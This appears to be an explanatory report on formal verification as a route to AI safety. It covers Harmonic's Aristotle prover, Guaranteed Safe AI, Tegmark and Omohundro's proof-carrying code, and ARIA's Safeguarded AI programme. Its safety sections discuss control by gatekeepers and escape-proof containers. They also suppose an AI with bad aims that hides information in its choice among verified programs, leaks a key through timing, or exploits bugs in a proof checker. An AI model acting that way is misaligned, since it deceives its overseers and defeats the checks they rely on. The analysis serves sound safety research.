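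Harmonic's example is Heartbleed, a flaw in the OpenSSL security library that was made public in 2014. An attacker could send a short message, claim that it was long and receive part of the server's memory in reply. In the example, the property to be proved is written in English as "The response is never longer than the request." A proof that this holds for every request would rule out the flaw, but only if someone had thought to specify that property.

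Some useful properties can be checked without such foresight. The C standard leaves the result of certain actions undefined, including reading beyond the end of a block of memory. A tool can look for these actions in any C program without a new specification, and Harmonic's release covers some of them.

The properties that Aristotle suggests need more care. Engineers can see which ones it failed to prove, but a requirement that it didn't suggest and they didn't think of will be missing from the list. De Moura, Lean's creator, discussed the growing importance of specifications with Lorica (2026) in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* As AI writes more of the proofs, deciding what to prove becomes a larger part of people's work.

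The trusted base also grows, because Harmonic's compiler has to represent C correctly in Lean and the ordinary C compiler has to turn the same source code into correct machine code. Anthropic removed the need to trust the C compiler by working on compiled code. Its paper *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of 123 compiled open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs still need an accurate description of what the processor does with each instruction.

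Harmonic's main example in C is LibTomMath, a library for arithmetic on very large integers. The programming language Tcl and the Dropbear SSH server use it. Antipov (2026) reports in *ИИ научился математически доказывать, что код рабочий. Осталось убедить в этом компьютер* that Aristotle fixed three bugs in the library. Aristotle also made modular exponentiation, a basic operation in cryptography, 31–38% faster in Harmonic's own tests, and proved that the new version meets the same specification as the old one. This is a good use of the method because it lets engineers rewrite delicate code without fear of changing the answers. But attackers can sometimes work out a secret key from how long an exponentiation takes. A proof that the answers are correct doesn't rule this out, so someone would have to specify the timing separately.

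In a circuit design by the chip company Tensordyne, Aristotle found bugs that appeared only after 110,000 clock cycles. Simulation easily misses such bugs because engineers would have to run the right long sequence of inputs, whereas a proof covers every sequence. Jonathan Ko, a verification engineer at Tensordyne, also values Aristotle for comparing the written specifications with the circuit and pointing out ambiguities. Antipov cautions that no one has yet independently compared Harmonic's results with those of other tools.

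### A fusion experiment

Researchers affiliated with General Atomics tried Aristotle at the DIII-D National Fusion Facility in San Diego, which operates a tokamak, a machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields. They described the results in an abstract for a November 2026 workshop of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and EconoTimes summarises the abstract.

The researchers first gave Aristotle some Verilog code already in use in a Thomson-scattering diagnostic, an instrument that measures the plasma by how it scatters laser light. Aristotle found several rare errors, which they say could have taken days to find by hand.

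The other exercise is the one Harmonic promotes. DIII-D said that Aristotle had rebuilt part of its reactor-control software in four hours, according to KSL's *Robinhood CEO's AI startup Harmonic expands into software, chip design verification* (2026). Given one research paper and a 254-word prompt, Aristotle wrote C code to calculate the attachment fraction, which indicates to what extent the plasma's exhaust is in direct, hot contact with the plates that receive it. It also wrote a Verilog version for an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, and proved on the first attempt that the two versions are equivalent bit for bit.

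This means both versions return the same output for every input, including any rounding. Engineers who have tested the C code can then move the calculation to faster hardware without changing the answers.

The proof shows that the two versions are equivalent, but both could still be wrong for the reactor. Aristotle wrote both from the same paper, so if it misread a formula or used the wrong unit for a temperature, both contain the mistake. Comparing the new code with the code DIII-D already runs would be a stronger test, although the old code could also be wrong. Mitchell Clark of DIII-D says Aristotle also verified the safety of the C code, but safety here means a property of the program, such as never reading outside its own memory. Physicists have to find out by experiment whether the calculation helps control a plasma, which depends on the physics in the paper, the sensors and the machine's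 response.

### Where verified systems fail

Older verified systems often failed where verified code met something outside the proof. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, by Pedro Fonseca and colleagues (2017), reported 16 bugs found by reading and testing the code of three such systems. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results. The proofs had relied on false assumptions, mostly about the interfaces between verified and unverified components.

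One of the three systems included a verified version of Raft, a method for keeping copies of data identical on several computers even when some of them fail. Most companies run other versions of Raft. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) covers two of these, the etcd and HashiCorp libraries. Rohan Padhye and Hillel Wayne used AI to help describe them in TLA+, a formal language for modelling such systems. A proof about a model is of little use if the real library behaves differently, so they also used trace validation, which compares recorded runs of the software with the behaviour the model allows. The recordings include only what happened during those runs, so the link between the model and the software still depends on testing.

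Controllers for physical equipment need assumptions about their sensors too. Junior (2026), in *ESBMC-Arduino*, studied 123 programs for small industrial controllers. Existing open-source verifiers had treated numbers as integers of unlimited size, but some of these controllers store them in 16 bits, which allows a maximum of 32,767. A proof about unlimited integers would not detect errors caused by this limit. Suppose a water-level sensor gives readings from 0 to 1,023 and the program multiplies them by 100. A full tank should give 102,300, but in 16 bits the number wraps round to −28,772 and the high-level alarm does not sound.

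Switching to 16-bit numbers was not enough. The check then found no real defects but raised false alarms about 54 of the 123 programs, because it included sensor readings that the hardware can never produce. When Junior added a description of each board, including the range of its inputs, all 54 false alarms disappeared without any change to the programs. The hardware description is a small example of the world models on which some proposals for safe AI depend.

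Companies with long experience of formal verification also use other checks. Apple has used formal verification in chip design for more than 15 years. For its cryptography library, corecrypto, the company defines the properties to be proved itself and combines the proofs with conventional testing, simulation and independent review.

### Facts about the world

An early version of Aristotle would attempt almost any question, and people asked it about biology, medicine and economics. When Labenz later asked Aristotle to prove that "all is love", it declined because the statement was philosophical. Tenev told The Cognitive Revolution that the first version would have built a theory of the subject and correctly proved that the statement is probably true. Such a proof would not be very impressive, because a system that can choose its own definitions of "all" and "love" can prove nearly anything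 about them.

Tenev also finds it conceivable that Aristotle will one day take news from the internet, turn it into axioms and use them to check facts, though this is not Harmonic's focus now. He gave a more promising example from astronomy, asking when he could next see a total solar eclipse from within 50 miles of Palo Alto. Here the assumptions are the laws of motion and some very precise measurements, which astronomers have tested for centuries. News reports are much weaker premises. Suppose that a newspaper reports a mayor's resignation and the law then requires an election:

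```
axiom Resigned : Prop
axiom Election : Prop
axiom report : Resigned
axiom law : Resigned → Election

theorem election_due : Election := law report
```

The first two lines introduce the propositions that the mayor has resigned and that an election is due. The next two assume that the report is true and that the law works as described. Lean accepts the theorem, and would accept it even if the newspaper had made the story up, because the kernel checks only that the conclusion follows from the assumptions. Lean's manual explains that people can trust a proof that uses an axiom only as far as the axiom is true and consistent with the other axioms.

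Contradictory reports are worse, because if a second newspaper denies the resignation and the system adds that denial as another axiom, it can prove any statement. The system would have to choose which report to accept before it started, and Lean provides no way to make that choice. It could instead assume only that each newspaper printed its story, which is easy to confirm, but then it could not conclude that an election is due.

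Small doubts about premises also add up. If an argument needs ten independent premises and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%. Formal proof can still be useful because it makes the premises explicit, so people know what to investigate. In a dispute about the news, though, people usually disagree about the premises rather than the logic.

Achim expects that by 2030 AI will have produced consistent theories for anything scientists can pose mathematically, and that a shortage of data will then hold science back. There might be five theories that unite quantum mechanics with general relativity, and physicists would have to build new colliders to find out which is right. The date is speculative, since Aristotle's published successes are mostly proofs of statements that people supplied, and inventing a theory of physics is a different task. But he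 is right that proof wouldn't settle which theory is correct, because Lean could accept every derivation in all five even though at most one describes the universe.

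## Would verified outputs make a powerful AI system safe?

People who call an AI system trustworthy may mean any of the following:

- Its answers are true.
- Acting on its answers does no harm.
- The system has acceptable aims, so it won't deceive its users or work against them.

A machine-checked proof shows that an answer is correct, provided the formal statement matches the question. It rules out a harm only if the statement says that the harm won't occur. Suppose Harmonic's Aristotle found a fast way to factor large numbers and proved that it works. The proof would be correct, but criminals could use the method to break some of the encryption that protects the internet.

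A system that aimed to mislead people could still prove theorems that Lean's kernel would accept, so a verified proof tells us nothing about the system's aims. Achim's remark that Harmonic has solved the trustworthiness question therefore holds for whether verified outputs are true, but not for whether the system is harmful or what it aims to do.

### Tenev's answer on safety

In the early-2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz asked the founders whether they worried about safety. Tenev said they were "not so worried" for now, because the system's outputs were constrained. He expected the earliest dangers from AI to look like cybersecurity incidents, in which models run on their own and send requests to other systems. Aristotle could not send a request to anyone's Gmail account. Tenev conceded that Harmonic would have to take safety much more seriously once it connected the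 model to the outside world and the outputs were no longer just Lean files.

The argument is good when applied to a theorem prover. Suppose a user supplies a theorem, lets the system search for a proof and keeps only the proof checker's verdict. However capable the system is, and whatever its goals, it passes on only one bit of information, which is whether the checker accepted a proof. It could withhold a proof or try to exploit a bug in the checker, but it could do little else.

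With code, people use the output as well as the verdict. Since October 2026 Aristotle has worked on C programs and circuit designs, including code meant for the DIII-D reactor. Many programs meet any given specification, so the system can choose among them. If 1,024 programs would pass, that choice can carry 10 bits of hidden information, and real specifications allow far more programs than that. A system with bad aims could choose a program that leaks a secret key through its timing but still satisfies every property the engineers asked it to prove.

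None of this suggests that Aristotle has bad aims, and engineers still decide whether to install its code. But Tenev's reason for not worrying is now much weaker, because a C program can do anything the machine running it allows.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some safety researchers want to prove things about harm directly. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of proposals in which an AI system comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, such as a proof that the chance of a particular disaster is below one in a million. The guarantee depends on three components:

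- The world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain about them.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For a fusion reactor, the world model would predict how the plasma responds to each command. The specification might require the plates that receive the exhaust to stay below a certain temperature. The verifier would have to show that the control code keeps the plates below that temperature in the model. Aristotle's proof for DIII-D was much narrower, since it compared two programs and did not model the plasma.

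Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, people can verify only how a program's outputs relate to its inputs. That fairly describes Harmonic's published examples, such as the requirement that a server's response never be longer than the request.

The paper also grades the possible versions of each component. Its scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, and a formal proof reaches level 9, or level 10 if people can read and check it themselves, so Aristotle would score well. The scale for specifications runs from 0 to 7, where level 7 would capture everything humans might want in every context. Harmonic's examples would be around level 3, which covers hand-written specifications of limited properties. Aristotle could therefore find and check proofs, but someone else would have to supply the world model and the specification of harm.

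Harmonic and Guaranteed Safe AI share a method, but the paper shows no formal tie between them, and none of its seventeen authors lists Harmonic as an affiliation. The paper does discuss an AI agent, much like the early Aristotle, that interacts only with a theorem prover and adds to a library of formal facts. Dalrymple and colleagues would use such an agent to automate the expert work of verification. They think it would have little opportunity to seek power, because it takes no actions in the world and learns only mathematics and computer science. The early Aristotle met the condition about actions better than the one about knowledge, because it would attempt questions about medicine and economics.

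### When the world model is wrong

A proof of safety applies to a model of the world, so the real risk also depends on how closely that model matches reality. The following calculation is this report's illustration and is not from the paper.

Let *P* be the model's probabilities for the possible outcomes of running a system, and let *Q* be the real probabilities. The total variation distance between *P* and *Q* is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same event. If the model gives some event a 30% chance, the real chance is 32%, and no other event has a larger gap, the distance is 0.02.

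Harm is one of these events. Call it *H*. If the verifier proves that *P*(*H*) is at most ε, and the distance between *P* and *Q* is at most δ, then

*Q*(*H*) ≤ *P*(*H*) + |*Q*(*H*) − *P*(*H*)| ≤ ε + δ.

Suppose ε is 0.000001 and δ is 0.01. The proof puts the risk at one in a million, but the bound on the real risk is 1.0001%, nearly all of it from error in the model. Halving the model's error would cut that bound almost in half, far more than making the proof a thousand times stronger would.

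This is a worst case. The real risk could be far lower, because the model's errors might concern harmless events. But if a powerful AI system searches through millions of plans for one that passes the verifier, it will tend to find plans whose dangers the model underestimates. So δ has to be small for the plan the system picks, not just for typical plans.

Errors also add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that is wrong with probability at most *p* at each step. A plan proved safe for *n* steps then stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.001, this lower bound is about 99% for 10 steps but 37% for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period, monitoring whether events match the model, and switching to a simpler backup when they don't.

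Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only moves the problem to showing that the model matches reality. Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

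She adds that a model can be cautious instead of precise, for example by predicting only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. In the calculation above, the model would allow a range of probabilities, and the proof would have to work for all of them. If the true probability lies within that range, δ disappears. This is an improvement, but a wider range leaves fewer useful plans that anyone can prove safe, and people still need evidence from outside the proof that the range is wide enough.

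In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds objects that monitoring would be pointless if anyone really believed the guarantee. The objection is unfair, because the guarantee holds only if the model is accurate, and monitoring tests whether it is. But the word "guaranteed" does invite the misunderstanding.

### The case for control by proof

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) present the most ambitious version of the idea in *Provably safe systems*. They expect future AI systems to be much better than people at finding weaknesses. Testing works only if people find a flaw before a cleverer adversary does. But no system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement, and a cheap, simple machine can check a proof regardless of the aims of the AI that wrote it.

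They therefore want powerful computers to run only proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it meets a specification. Secure hardware would block anything else. In their example, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA and spread it with drones. The design software, the chips running it, the DNA synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof before acting, and the plot would have to get past all of them. AI would discover the algorithms and write the code and the proofs, while people kept control of the specifications, with AI helping them notice omissions.

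In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, Tegmark proposes using the most powerful neural networks only to discover knowledge and export it as ordinary verified software, without deploying the networks themselves. If the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio invented a way to fly a rocket to the space station, Tegmark says, people would ask him to write the code and then verify it, rather than put him on board to steer. Tegmark's team gave AI models specifications and asked for a program and a proof. The models succeeded 27% of the time in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, a language designed for verification. He expected those figures to rise soon.

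This is the best argument for relying on proof, because proof would work even if nobody could tell what goals an AI system had. The proof checkers would need to be very good, though, because a superintelligent system might exploit bugs like those that people using AI found in Lean's kernel in July 2026.

Hatfield-Dodds raises two further problems with Tegmark's plan. He doubts that explicit software can match neural networks at the things they do best, so companies that gave up the networks would lose to competitors that kept them. He also thinks a tool is easy to turn into an agent, because someone only has to ask it for the best next action, carry out the answer and repeat.

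Omohundro replied that a "gatekeeper" should stand between the AI and any equipment it could affect, and let through only outputs that have a valid proof. That would stop the loop wherever a gatekeeper is in place. An AI developer could still leave it out, so Tegmark and Omohundro call for global standards that require hardware makers to include such checks.

### Proofs about physical things

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, objects that proofs apply to symbols, whereas the dangers are physical. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021 using software that engineers had formally verified to check for internal faults. The proof did not cover the descent itself or the possibility of a defective transistor in the computer, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software.

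He is especially sceptical about DNA machines that require a proof of safety. He argues that scientists would have to simulate a human body for years to predict exactly how a new virus would affect people. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of simulated time for a single, very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need detailed data about a particular body. Google scientists spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data.

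In a comment on *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, Omohundro replied that engineers can design new systems to be verifiable, so they don't need to verify existing ones. He expected AI provers to make this much easier, and named Harmonic among the companies making rapid progress. He later explained that a biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and the machine making the DNA would need to prove only that it makes nothing else. This looks feasible, but it is much more modest than the proposal in the 2023 paper, in which design software would produce only what was "provably safe for humans".

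Ammann suggests an intermediate option. To show that a virus can't infect people, scientists would model each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells, and check that none of them helps the virus get in. They would have to simulate only a tiny patch of cell membrane. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but that is an acceptable tradeoff for safety. It would not cover every danger. For example, Dickson mentions that gene editing could insert a harmful sequence directly into human cells.

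Another of his objections is harder to answer. Suppose a laboratory buys a DNA machine along with a valid proof that it is safe. The laboratory still needs to know that this is the machine described in the proof. The factory might have made a mistake or built in a backdoor, and inspecting every wire is impractical. Users of an online chatbot can't inspect the machine at all. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest hardware that erases its secret keys when it detects tampering, but this protects better against later changes to the machine than against faults introduced at the factory.

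### The missing definition of harm

Even a perfect model of the world would not identify which outcomes count as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has an easy general definition of harm, although researchers have proposed some definitions. Whether a chatbot's advice harms someone depends on many facts about that person's life, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could instead require the chatbot never to give advice it believes is harmful. To verify that the chatbot meets this requirement, someone would have to find out what it believes, which requires the research into models' inner workings that Harmonic hoped to avoid.

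Substitutes that are easier to measure have a different weakness, which is that a powerful system could satisfy them without preventing harm. A hospital system might measure harm by counting complaints, and in ordinary use the two could rise and fall together. But a powerful system that had to keep complaints low might discourage patients from complaining.

The problem arises even in software. A commenter on Dickson's post imagines trying to prove that no series of ordinary requests from a program will ever trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. The proof would need a description of every system the program might contact. It is much easier to prove that a program does what its owner wants than to prove that it harms nothing else.

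Ammann would have people specify the particular conditions a system must avoid in each use, such as an overload on a power line, rather than define harm in general. She considers this approach suitable for electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. The approach is sensible engineering, but its guarantees would apply to narrow uses of AI, while many of the worst fears concern systems that can do almost anything.

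One commenter on her post asked how much valuable work would qualify if people used powerful AI only for tasks with provably correct and unique answers. David Dalrymple, joint lead author of the 2024 paper, later estimated between 5% and 12% of GDP in *Alignment with Awakening*, a July 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution. He gave the example of designing a protective mask. People would specify its cost, weight and efficiency, then add perhaps fifty tie-breaking rules, such as preferring the smoothest shape, until only one design could win. The AI would have to prove that its design was the winner. It could give that answer or refuse, but it could not hide a message in the design. This restriction would restore the safety of a theorem prover that returns only a verdict, but it would exclude most of the economy.

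### What happened to Safeguarded AI

Dalrymple had been trying to build such a system with public money. He designed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid a team to develop specialised AI models. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have most of the necessary abilities. The agency moved the £18 million it had set aside to tools for modelling and verification. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems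 and air traffic control, which now use the internet to send data that once went through dedicated wires. He also hoped that AI companies would train their models with the tools. Like Harmonic's founders, he valued the kernel's feedback, which is harder to cheat than a set of tests.

Ammann took over the programme and set out its new direction in May 2026. In the second programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), she also gives a political reason for the change, which is that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

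She writes that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", so people need better ways to examine them. Her list of open problems still includes Dickson's question about whether a proof describes the machine in front of the buyer. She also accepts that the help people can get from AI "still depends on how aligned and reliable these systems are", which is a significant concession for a method meant to work with untrusted AI. A likely reason for this dependence is that AI will also help write the models and specifications, and a checker can't detect a misleading assumption in them.

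Dalrymple's views have changed more than the programme has. By July 2026 he had left as director to pursue an agenda he calls "Alignment with Awakening". He told The Cognitive Revolution that he still considers the original plan technically possible, and thinks engineers could build containers that a superintelligent system could not escape for another twenty or thirty years. But the plan needed every developer with enough computing power to follow it, and he no longer expects that, partly because China is trying to end its dependence on chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML. He argues that China's leaders have little reason to agree to slow down once they believe this effort might succeed.

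Dalrymple has also become more hopeful about the aims of AI systems. He believes that moral truths exist and that wisdom consists in perceiving them. For years he questioned each new language model to see whether it was becoming wise, and concluded that it was not. In 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 began to change his mind. He now expects many well-meaning AI systems to exist alongside some rogue ones, and wants the well-meaning ones to work together to defend people.

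Verified software is still important to this plan. Dalrymple thinks AI systems will need to prove things to each other to cooperate closely, and he expects them to become the main users of the tools ARIA is funding. They could also use the tools to build reliable defences against rogue systems.

His evidence that models are becoming wise is weak for anyone else, because it rests largely on his own judgement of conversations with them. A model that had only learned to sound wise might give the same answers. He also considers two later models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, to be steps backwards, so progress has been uneven even by his account. The original plan was meant to be safe even if AI systems had bad aims, but the new one depends on enough of them having good aims, and no proof about their outputs can establish that.
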